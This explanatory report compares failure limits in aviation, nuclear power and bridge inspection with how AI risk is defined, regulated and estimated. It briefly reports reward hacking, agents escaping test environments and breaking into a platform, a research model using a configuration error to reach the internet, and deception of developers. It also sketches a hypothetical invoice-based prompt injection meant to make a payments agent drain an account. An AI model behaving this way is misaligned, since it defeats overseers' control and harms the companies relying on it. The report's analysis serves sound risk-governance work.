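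The first loss of a Boeing 777 supports both views. In January 2008, ice blocked the fuel supply to both engines of a British Airways flight as it approached Heathrow, and the plane landed short of the runway. British investigators found that the certification rules had not covered this kind of blockage because nobody had recognised the risk. Everyone survived, and engineers redesigned the part where the ice had collected.

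The 737 MAX shows that experience with earlier designs helps little with a new part. Boeing had been building 737s for 50 years, but no earlier 737 had flown with a system that worked the way MCAS did on the MAX. The MAX crashed twice in about half a million flights, a rate more than ten times the average for airliners at the time.

Service experience therefore probably explains most of the long fall in accidents, with prior analysis keeping new designs safe enough for airlines to gain that experience. No one has separated the two effects precisely, since each accident also changes how engineers analyse the next design. Learning from service works because airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, mostly in similar aircraft, and can survive an occasional disaster. Nuclear engineers have only about 400 power reactors of many different designs to learn from, and a single accident can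 force a whole region to evacuate, so they have to rely much more on getting the analysis right the first time.

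## What counts as a failure of an AI system today?

Boeing, TEPCO and the designers of the Minneapolis bridge all made mistakes in setting or meeting written requirements. Developers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, have hardly any written requirements for most of what their models do.

### Trained rather than specified

Developers make a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They first train the model to predict text well, then adjust the weights further so that its answers and actions score highly with human raters or automatic checks. A large model has many billions of weights, and nobody assigns a function to any of them. An analyst doing a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) would therefore have no list of parts to start from.

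The nearest thing to a requirement is the score, and a model can earn a high score without doing what its developer wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and OpenAI now uses extra controls in training to discourage it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The computer on the Airbus at Warsaw also did what its engineers had specified rather than what they wanted. The engineers could find and change the rule about weight on the wheels, but that is much harder when a rule is spread across billions of numbers in a model.

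Developers publish descriptions of the behaviour they want, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These documents settle some cases, such as a request for help with a nerve agent, but they can't settle whether a summary of a contract is good enough. A user's requirements can also conflict with the developer's, as when a user asks for malware and the model writes a program that works.

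Failure is easier to define for a single use. A hospital that wants a model to check prescriptions could list the dangerous drug combinations and require the model to flag at least 999 in 1,000 prescriptions that contain one. By the 3/p rule, the hospital could demonstrate this by testing the model on about 3,000 dangerous prescriptions without a miss, provided that they resembled its real ones. The developer also sells the model to lawyers, programmers and schoolchildren, and can't write such a list for everything they will ask.

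### Mistakes, break-ins, capabilities and harm

In discussions of AI, "failure" and "threshold" can have several meanings. Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can act through software tools, to repair its programs.

The agent might write a repair that doesn't work, which is a wrong output. It might write a good repair but use a password it came across to enter a server that nobody told it to touch, which is an unauthorised action. Another unauthorised action occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Testers might discover that the model could break into well-protected systems if asked, which means it has crossed a capability threshold, even if it has never broken into anything. A hospital's computers might go down and a patient might die. That is harm, and it could result from a wrong output, an unauthorised action or a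 criminal's use of a model that worked correctly.

A capability threshold therefore measures a hazard, like the hot, pressurised contents of the chemical vessel. Crossing the threshold may even be a success, because developers are trying to build capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, made a template for companies following a draft of the European code described below. It defines an unacceptable level of risk as one that would be unacceptable "without adequate safety and security measures". This implies that the same level can be acceptable with adequate measures, unlike a bridge collapse, which is a failure whatever measures were in place.

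The closest parallel in aviation to crossing a capability threshold is probably the level A software label, which calls for more checking but does not mean that the software has failed. A failure can still occur if testers don't notice that a model has crossed the threshold, or if the developer goes ahead without the required safeguards. An unnoticed crossing is similar to a latent failure, although the testing has failed rather than the model.

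### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has happened. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also define a "catastrophic risk", which is harm that might happen. The RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its definitions, as amended by the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), are nearly identical to those in *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), archived by AGORA.

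| Term | People | Money | Other conditions | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incident (EU) | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | No figure, but includes serious harm to property | Also covers irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law and serious harm to the environment | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm |
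| Catastrophic risk (California, New York) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss in one incident | The model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or evade control | None for the risk itself, but the largest developers regularly submit summaries of risks from internal use |
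| Critical safety incident (California, New York) | One death or injury, if it results from loss of control or from theft of or tampering with the weights | No separate figure | Also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and some deception of the developer | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours in both if lives are in imminent danger |

Neither state's law explains where the figure of 50 people comes from. An earlier version of SB 53 used 100 deaths, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) shows that New York's law did too before it was amended. The definition covers only "foreseeable and material" risks but does not specify how likely a risk must be to count as material.

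The conditions in the fourth column exclude a lot. Suppose engineers relied on a model's faulty calculation for a gusset plate, and the bridge fell and killed 60 people. This would not count as a catastrophic risk under California or New York law, because the model did not help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade anyone's control. The EU's broader definition includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly, but the law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that many of its terms are undefined or vague and that companies have criticised this. The reporting duty in the table also covers little so far, because the EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, according to the law firm Freshfields.

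The two American laws mostly cover incidents that have already caused harm. California's legislators narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm, according to another California Assembly analysis. New York's original law also covered events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk" of critical harm, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. Nuclear engineers would probably prefer New York's original definition. The automatic shutdown at the Salem plant failed twice in 1983 without hurting anyone, and the NRC learned from those failures without waiting for another.

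The exception is that developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, even if it harms nobody, as long as the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law excludes deception that a test was designed to bring out, presumably to avoid discouraging developers from testing for it.

A model's escape from a test is therefore not a critical safety incident if the model does not deceive its developer in this way, injures nobody and does only modest damage. Such an escape can still lead to a lawsuit. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over at least 80 incidents in which its agents had escaped testing environments, according to a headline item in EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

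### Limits that companies set for themselves

None of these laws sets a level of risk above which a company may not release a model. The EU comes closest, in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The code is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must define levels of risk in advance, in terms of measurable capabilities, and should release a model only if all its systemic risks are acceptable. Georgetown University's CSET points out that the company itself decides what is acceptable. But CSET sees value in requiring the company to decide early, because it then can't relax its standard when it wants to release a particular model.

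SB 53 similarly requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework that sets out their own thresholds and safeguards, and then to comply with it. But in aviation, the FAA sets the limit. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that a federal law should let agencies set standards and hold companies to them. However, an agency might know less than the companies do, and its standards could soon be out of date. New York has moved partway towards agency-set standards by giving its regulator broad power to write rules. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) contrasts this with California's approach.

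Three leading developers have written frameworks along these lines:

| Developer and version | Main dangers | What triggers action | What should follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | A "High" or "Critical" rating | At High, safeguards before release. At Critical, safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, AI that automates AI research | A capability threshold for each danger | Safeguards and published reports on the remaining risk |
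| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI that automates AI research | A "critical capability level" | Tighter security for the weights, and a safety case before release |

OpenAI's framework aims to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. To comply with the law, OpenAI therefore has to consider much smaller disasters than its own definition covers.

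The frameworks also differ in what happens if the safeguards aren't ready. Anthropic used to promise to pause development in that case. Its February 2026 policy dropped the promise, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

A reasonable argument for this change is that a careful company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But the same model can now be too dangerous to continue with one month and acceptable the next because a rival has caught up. No regulator would let an aircraft manufacturer leave out the third lock on a thrust reverser because a competitor was about to deliver its aircraft first. The FAA can refuse because the rule binds both manufacturers, but AI developers have no such rule.

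### Astra reaches Critical

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level on its own scale. Astra was the first model to put a company in this position. OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet its stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations test the model before release, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

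On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI decided that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on September 3, according to AFP.

OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity describes what the model could do without safeguards, and the company justified the release by arguing that its safeguards were good enough. The rating might alarm a reader used to aviation, where the top grade, "catastrophic", is for failure conditions that manufacturers must make almost impossible. OpenAI's use of "critical" is closer to the word's meaning in a reactor, where it describes normal operation under control. The rating is also becoming common at OpenAI, which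 had given it to two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by November 18.

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a model that reached the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI itself judged whether a model had reached that level, which safeguards were adequate and whether it had done enough. In August it was also rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were nearing or crossing the thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The revision may well make the rules stricter, and OpenAI did tighten its safeguards that summer, but engineers prefer not to revise a limit just as they reach it.

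A much smaller event led to a broader halt. On September 20, OpenAI's monitors caught a research model using a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating all its most capable models until October 1, EconoTimes reported. It also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that models and their safeguards must pass before each new stage, from research to employee use to public release. This gives OpenAI several points at which it can stop, whether or not a model has crossed a capability threshold.

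### Red lines

Some researchers want limits that apply however good a model's safeguards are. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, leading AI companies promised to name the thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This wording permits a Critical model with good safeguards. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses "red line" in a stricter sense, to mean a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, but notes that the term has no agreed definition.

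In March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety proposed five red lines. They would rule out any AI system that:

- can make copies or better versions of itself unless people expressly agree and take part;
- tries to gain more power or influence than it should have;
- gives people substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction;
- can carry out cyberattacks on its own that do serious financial or comparable damage;
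- can regularly mislead the people who design or regulate it about whether it might cross the other lines.

The list mixes capabilities with behaviour. Monitors can watch for a model that seeks power and stop it, but a model that is able to carry out a serious cyberattack has crossed the line even if it never tries. On a literal reading, a model that meets OpenAI's definition of Critical has probably crossed the fourth line or come very close to it. Defenders of the release could answer that the finished product, with its safeguards, can't do what the bare model can. The scientists' wording doesn't settle whether "AI system" means the model or the product.

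In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Apparently, no such agreement was in place by late November.

On November 30, 2026, OpenAI called on leading developers to accept shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before crossing each new capability threshold. The limits could rise as safety improves. The company would rather not build superintelligent AI than risk losing control of it, according to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (2026).

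Shared limits would remove Anthropic's reason for not pausing alone, but it is hard to decide what to measure. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but developers can compare models fairly only if they test them on the same text in the same way. It also doesn't measure harm directly, since two models that predict text equally well may differ greatly in how much damage they could do to a power grid. OpenAI would combine it with other tests.

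### What experts agree on

For a white paper hosted by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, Schuett and colleagues invited 379 experts in autumn 2024 to rate 98 statements about thresholds, and 166 took part. Ratings ran from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56 on average), and almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can affect how people set them (1.54). They firmly opposed letting AI companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed letting governments set them alone (−0.42).

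Respondents were most divided over thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Both American laws use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations to decide which models to cover, and the EU uses 10²⁵ to identify the models it presumes to be riskiest. These thresholds are easy to check, but a better training method can produce a more dangerous model with less computing. Respondents mostly agreed that computing power alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20).

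People who worked in the private sector also differed from the rest:

| Statement | Private sector | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Computing thresholds should identify systems that need more scrutiny | −0.17 | 0.79 |
| Companies should notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.50 | 1.33 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | −0.08 | 0.70 |

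Only about two dozen respondents came from the private sector, so these averages are rough. The survey also had no question about whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made support for them look stronger than it was. It took place almost two years before any OpenAI model reached Critical.

On average, respondents agreed that a company should pause development and deployment if its model crosses a red line (1.27). They were neutral about a strict rule against releasing a model that exceeds a risk threshold (0.00), mainly because methods for estimating the risk are unreliable.

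On average, they also supported basing AI's risk thresholds partly on those of other safety-critical fields (0.61), but worried that such thresholds might not apply to AI (0.82). *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account on the OECD's AI policy site, describes a similar disagreement at a 2025 summit in Paris, where nuclear and aviation specialists met AI developers. Some participants argued that AI is too new and too general, and has too little accident data, for precise limits. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when its engineers began to discuss such limits.

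## How do these industries judge AI in their own equipment?

Failure is easier to define for a program with one job, such as finding runways or cracks, than for general-purpose AI, where specialists may disagree about limits. Aviation, nuclear power and civil engineering restrict what single-purpose programs may do, and do not appear to have loosened their limits on failure for them.

### A network without requirements

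Makers of flight software trace code to written requirements and test it, but this works badly for a neural network. The code that runs the network is short and mostly multiplies and adds, so a few tests can exercise every line. Nearly all the network's behaviour comes from its weights, which nobody wrote to meet a requirement. A network could therefore pass the usual tests of its code and still mistake a motorway for a runway. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) calls the existing, requirement-driven framework unsuitable for certifying such systems.

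Manufacturers want to use neural networks anyway, because some tasks are very hard to write down as rules. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the example of seeing in poor visibility. Two of them work for helicopter makers and the third for an avionics company.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has introduced "learning assurance", a counterpart to the development assurance that manufacturers use for ordinary software. Developers have to justify the data and training as well as the finished network.

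They first define an operational design domain, the conditions in which they intend the network to work. For a network that finds the runway in a camera image, these might be daylight, visibility of at least 5 kilometres, an approach angle of 2 to 4 degrees and a paved runway without snow. The evidence that the network works doesn't apply outside this domain, so an aircraft that enters fog needs a way to detect it and stop using the network.

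The data have to be representative of the domain. Dividing the domain into 5 kinds of daylight, 6 of weather, 10 distances and 20 angles gives 6,000 combinations, so 60,000 test images would average only ten for each. Even then, if every picture of rain came from two airports, the network might have learned to recognise those airports. EASA (2026) expects developers to control how they select and label data, test the network's robustness, and watch for changes in its performance once it is in service.

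EASA also sorts AI by how much it decides:

| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to a decision |
| 1 | Assists a person, for example by suggesting a radio frequency to a pilot |
| 2 | Decides or acts under a person's oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time |

These levels are separate from the severity of a failure. A Level 1 system that misled a crew close to the ground could contribute to a catastrophe, and the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would still apply. EASA says AI "cannot lower safety expectations", and it asks for more evidence as the risk and the reliance on AI increase. For now, this probably keeps learned components out of functions whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic, unless conventional equipment can catch their errors. There is no agreed way to show that a network meets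 the requirements of the top software level.

Much of this is still in draft. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works alongside them. Comments closed in March 2026. In September, according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA applies its guidance to individual projects through special conditions. One project is an AI system for detecting other aircraft, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

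The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning, known as ARP6983 or ED-324, is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, formed a joint committee in 2019 to produce it. Their document on the standard, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. In late October 2026 the standard was still a draft, and the committee's page on EUROCAE's website, *WG-114*, gave a new target of December 31.

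In a July 2024 roadmap, the US FAA acknowledged that the industry had no method for assuring the safety of AI, according to Unmanned Airspace's *FAA's initial roadmap for AI safety assurance*. The agency favours small steps and existing aviation processes where they work. The Air Current reported that the FAA also wants the industry to treat AI as a tool rather than a human, which leaves responsibility with the people who build and use it.

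### Neural networks that avoid collisions

The best-studied case is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft from a family the FAA developed. It advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that there is no conflict. The original design looked up its advice in a table of about 2 gigabytes. To save memory and time, researchers proposed replacing the table with 45 small neural networks, whose roughly 600,000 numbers in total fit into less than 3 megabytes.

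*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes the networks. Each has 300 neurons and receives five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Because the networks only approximate the table, they might give bad advice for some combination of inputs that nobody had tested.

Researchers therefore listed ten properties that the networks should have. For example, a network should report no conflict if the other aircraft is far enough away. If another aircraft appears close by, the network should advise a strong turn, even if its previous advice was a weak turn the other way.

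Mathematicians can check such a property for every input in a range, which testing cannot do. Each neuron adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network's outputs are linear functions of its inputs. A program divides the range into regions in which no neuron switches, then uses linear programming, a standard method for linear problems, to search each region for an input that violates the property. If no region contains one, the property holds throughout the range.

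The number of regions makes checking difficult. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, so a checker is only practical if it can skip the ones that never occur. *Vehicle* (2022) reports that Reluplex, one of the first checkers, proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks. Checkers have also found inputs for which some of the networks violate a property.

But a network could have all ten properties and still steer an aircraft into a collision, because each property concerns only one piece of advice. A flight involves a series of them, and each turn changes the positions on which the next piece of advice depends. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the whole series. They worked backwards from collisions to find the earlier positions from which the networks' advice could lead to them. To keep the calculation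 manageable, they grouped similar positions, then made the groups smaller until they could confirm a collision with exact positions.

Bak and Tran assumed perfect sensors, immediate obedience to the networks, ideal turns and another aircraft that only flew straight. The networks still allowed collisions. Because these assumptions all favoured the networks, they make the result more convincing: a design that fails in ideal conditions is not ready for real ones. The same assumptions would have weakened a finding of no collisions.

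Networks can pass this kind of check. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) reports proofs for two simplified systems inspired by early versions of the FAA's system. The networks that failed were a compressed version of an early prototype, so the finding doesn't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. A proof covers only the aircraft movements in the model and the properties that somebody thought to write down. Engineers who use fault trees have the same difficulty when they choose the top event.

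### What a reactor operator may claim

In September 2024 the British and American nuclear regulators and the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC) published joint principles for AI. CNSC, ONR and NRC's *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024) sorts uses by how much a failure would matter and how far the AI acts without people:

| | People can check the output first | People have little or no time to check |
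|---|---|---|
| **Failure matters little** | The most freedom to use AI | The operator must keep the model up to date |
| **Failure could seriously affect safety** | Helping to design or maintain safety systems, with thorough checks | Control or protection of the reactor, where the AI must work or a sturdier system must cover for it |

It can be hard to tell which row a use belongs in. The regulators imagine an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a plant's turbine, which is not safety equipment. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor has to shut down more often. A plant that went from one automatic shutdown a year to three would triple its yearly chance of an automatic shutdown failing.

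For the bottom row, the main obstacle is that no method exists for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure. The regulators also think most AI systems are too complex for testing alone to give much assurance. Suppose a protection system must fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, and its conventional equipment fails once in 1,000. An independent AI backup would only have to work nine times out of ten. But if the operator can't justify even that figure, the operator can't count the backup, and the conventional equipment must reach 1 in 10,000 by itself.

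The regulators suggest relying on the equipment around the AI. For example, an AI system might choose a pump's speed to save electricity, while a simple controller keeps the speed between two safe values. The worst the AI could do is waste electricity. The regulators also recommend the simplest technology that will do the job, which often means not using AI. They are more favourable to AI where failure is tolerable and the benefit is clear, such as in a machine that handles hazardous material to reduce workers' exposure to radiation.

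These principles are neither requirements nor formal guidance, and each country still decides for itself. The NRC describes continuing international work to make oversight more consistent. In 2024 the three regulators reported little experience of AI in safety roles, with much of the activity still in research. Plants have started by using AI for office work. In November 2024 the owner of Diablo Canyon, in California, announced a generative AI tool that helps staff find information in the plant's documents, which an engineer can open to check a doubtful answer.

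### Finding cracks in bridges

Bridge inspection software examines photographs, often taken by a drone, and marks what look like cracks. It can miss a crack or raise a false alarm, for instance over a dark line on the paint. Accuracy, a common score in AI research, can hide both mistakes. Most of a bridge is not cracked, so a program that never reported a crack could be right 99% of the time. *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges* (Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues, 2026) cites a program that scored about 90% on concrete bridges but marked most surface irregularities as cracks.

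Bridge engineers prefer a probability of detection curve, which gives the chance of finding a crack of a particular length. Kompanets and colleagues estimated one for their own program from 239 photographs. If p is the probability of finding a crack a millimetres long, their curve is

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = 0.858 ln(a) − 1.890.

This table compares it with two published curves for human inspectors, one from a DNV GL industry recommendation and one from a study by Campbell and colleagues.

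| Crack length | Program | Inspectors (DNV GL) | Inspectors (Campbell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mm | 66% | 36% | 47% |
| 50 mm | 81% | 57% | 62% |
| 150 mm | 92% | 79% | 92% |
| 300 mm | 95% | 88% | 99.5% |

The program looks better at finding short cracks and perhaps worse at finding long ones. The 99.5% figure is doubtful, because Campbell's longest cracks were only about 137 millimetres long.

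The comparison also favours the program. Kompanets and colleagues could use only photographs in which inspectors had marked the crack's length on the steel, so the 239 cracks in the test included none that inspectors had missed. The marks may also have helped the program find the cracks.

False alarms are another problem. The program gives each suspected crack a score and raises an alarm if the score reaches a threshold chosen by its developers. A lower threshold means fewer missed cracks but more false alarms. Kompanets and colleagues chose a very low one, at which the program missed 10% of cracks and raised false alarms in 20% of images. *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that engineers can compare the detection rates of two methods only if their false alarm rates are the same. The inspectors' curves don't include a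 false alarm rate, so part of the program's lead may come from its low threshold.

Suppose a drone takes 10,000 photographs of a bridge, 100 of which show a crack. At these rates the program would find 90 of the cracks, miss 10 and raise false alarms in about 2,000 photographs. Someone would have to check nearly 2,100 photographs instead of 10,000. The curve also depends on the camera. With one camera that Kompanets and colleagues considered, each pixel covers 0.375 millimetres of steel at a distance of 3 metres and 0.75 millimetres at 6 metres, where cracks are harder to see. The camera and its distance from the steel are in effect part of the program's operational design domain.

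Kompanets and colleagues recommend the program as an addition to ordinary inspection. In one case study they cite, an inspector found 90% of cracks with the help of software and 60% without it. *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (2026) describes a similar division of work in many other inspections, in which software picks out suspicious areas and a person makes the final decision.

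There are good reasons to leave that decision with an engineer. A box drawn around a crack in a photograph doesn't show how fast the crack is growing, whether the bridge could stand without the cracked part, or whether to close the road. American rules require a qualified team leader to be at the bridge during routine inspections. An engineer had already seen the I-35W bridge's bowed plates before it collapsed but misjudged what they meant, so better detection would not have saved it.

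### When a person is the safeguard

In all three fields, a person or a simpler machine has to catch the software's mistakes, and the person may be the weaker safeguard. The nuclear regulators warn that some operators may stop checking an AI system that has worked well for a long time, while others may distrust it and ignore good advice. The bridge inspector in the example above would dismiss about 22 false alarms for every real crack, and might well dismiss some real cracks too. EASA thinks putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and wants authorities to ask whether the person can realistically perform their role when something goes wrong. The same question would have applied to Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS.

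EASA is also starting to consider AI without this safeguard. Its latest draft guidance, which EASA (2026) released for comment in June, extends to Level 3 systems, whose user may be far away or absent. Such a system would need either conventional equipment that keeps its outputs safe or enough evidence for people to rely on the AI alone.

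## Can AI failures be held below a numerical limit?

No law yet sets a probability of harm that an AI model must stay below. Researchers have proposed ways to choose such a limit and to estimate whether a model meets it. Estimating is harder than choosing the limit because the estimates are difficult to check.

### From a limit on risk to a limit on ability

In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI recommend that developers first decide how much risk is acceptable, and then use that limit to help work out which capabilities would be too dangerous without more safeguards. Decisions about a particular model would still rest mainly on capability thresholds, because testers can measure what a model can do more reliably than they can predict the harm it will cause.

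For example, a regulator might decide that releasing a model can add at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a cyberattack that blacks out a city. If 50 criminal groups would attempt such an attack each year, the model could raise each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 50,000. Testers would look for the level of hacking ability that gives this much help, and that level would become the capability threshold. But if there are really 500 groups, the same threshold allows ten times the intended risk.

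Capability thresholds that aren't based on a risk limit can be too strict or too loose. Koessler and colleagues found that developers mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster, not how likely it was to do so. A developer might therefore unknowingly accept much more risk from one danger than from another.

The regulator also has to say which harms the limit covers. American rocket launches used to have separate limits of 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The Federal Aviation Administration replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which left the total almost unchanged. Developers of general-purpose models may object that, like electricity suppliers, they cannot answer for everything their customers do. Koessler and colleagues reply that courts already decide which consequences a person is responsible for. A regulator could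 start with single events that cause large-scale harm and for which no other company could be held accountable.

Another difficulty is that some cyberattacks would happen anyway, so the limit should apply to the increase a model causes. If each developer may assume that its competitors will soon release similar models, each can argue that its own model adds very little, though together the models may add a lot.

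People from the nuclear and aviation industries discussed such limits with AI developers at the 2025 workshop in Paris organised by the OECD and the UK AI Security Institute. Several participants saw translating between risk and capability thresholds as a problem. Participants also warned against holding every danger to one standard of evidence, since there is a long record of cybercrime but not of AI acting on its own. They thought that precise probabilities can hide the value judgements behind them. The OECD's account, also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, credits these points only to "participants", so readers can't tell which ones came from the nuclear or aviation side.

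Behrens and Özcan also compared AI with food and medicines, for which governments set limits much as they do for nuclear power and aviation. American rules, for example, limit the pesticide residue in food, which a laboratory can measure. No instrument can measure the probability that an AI model will cause a disaster, so a regulator would have to judge the developer's reasoning.

### An agent that pays the bills

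In a hypothetical example, a company gives an AI agent access to its bank account and its servers, and the agent completes 100 tasks a day. The company defines four failure conditions and follows aviation practice in grading them by severity and requiring failures in each grade to be a hundred times rarer than those in the grade below.

| Severity | Failure condition | Limit per task | How often the limit allows it |
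|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A supplier receives a wrong payment, which staff correct that day | 1 in 100 | Once a day |
| Major | Customers lose a service for several hours | 1 in 10,000 | Three or four times a year |
| Hazardous | The company loses so much money or data that it may not survive | 1 in a million | Once in 27 years |
| Catastrophic | People die because a computer system fails, such as a hospital's | 1 in 100 million | Once in 2,700 years |

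Limits that may be reasonable for one company are too loose when many companies use the same agent. If 10,000 companies use it equally often, the last row allows three or four fatal failures a year. Keeping fatal failures to one a century across all of them would require a limit of about 1 in 37 billion tasks. Aviation avoids this mistake by defining "extremely improbable" for a whole fleet, and an AI regulator would have to do something similar. The regulator would also have to define a task, since one might take the agent a minute and another a week.

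Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, reject average human performance as a limit for safety-critical uses because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. An agent that makes no more mistakes than the clerks it replaces could still cause larger losses. A tired clerk might pay one invoice twice, whereas an agent that has misunderstood an instruction might pay every invoice twice overnight.

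### From a scenario to an estimate

One way to check whether a limit is met is to estimate the probability of each step leading to the harm. Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, want analysts to write out the whole chain of events, including the safeguards that might stop it, before assigning probabilities. A model's score on a hacking test is only one input to this calculation, because it leaves out who would use the model, whom they would attack, and what defences they would face.

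For the agent, one chain begins with a fraudster who hides an instruction in an invoice, telling the agent to empty the company's account. The probabilities below are invented:

| Step | If the steps are independent | If a good trick fools both filter and agent |
|---|---|---|
| A task includes such an invoice | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The filter misses the instruction | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| The agent obeys it | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
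| The bank lets the payment through | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| The company loses its money | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 400,000 |

The first estimate meets the limit of one in a million. The second exceeds it, although only one number has changed. As with the two pumps, multiplying the two average rates gives too low an answer, because an instruction that gets past the filter is probably also better than average at fooling the agent.

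Touzet and colleagues recommend Bayesian networks for such cases. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, and analysts can update them when new evidence arrives. Analysts can also replace each figure with a range and run thousands of combinations on a computer. This shows how uncertain the final answer is, though the answer still depends on the ranges they choose.

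An analyst also has to think of the chain before assessing it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a method for finding more chains. Since nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, assessors go through the system's abilities, its knowledge, its access to the outside world, and the areas of life it might damage. They imagine each of these in turn at its highest plausible level while the others stay the same. For the agent, they might ask what it could do with access to all the bank accounts instead of one. They also look separately for harm from things the agent does badly and from things it does well but shouldn't do at all.

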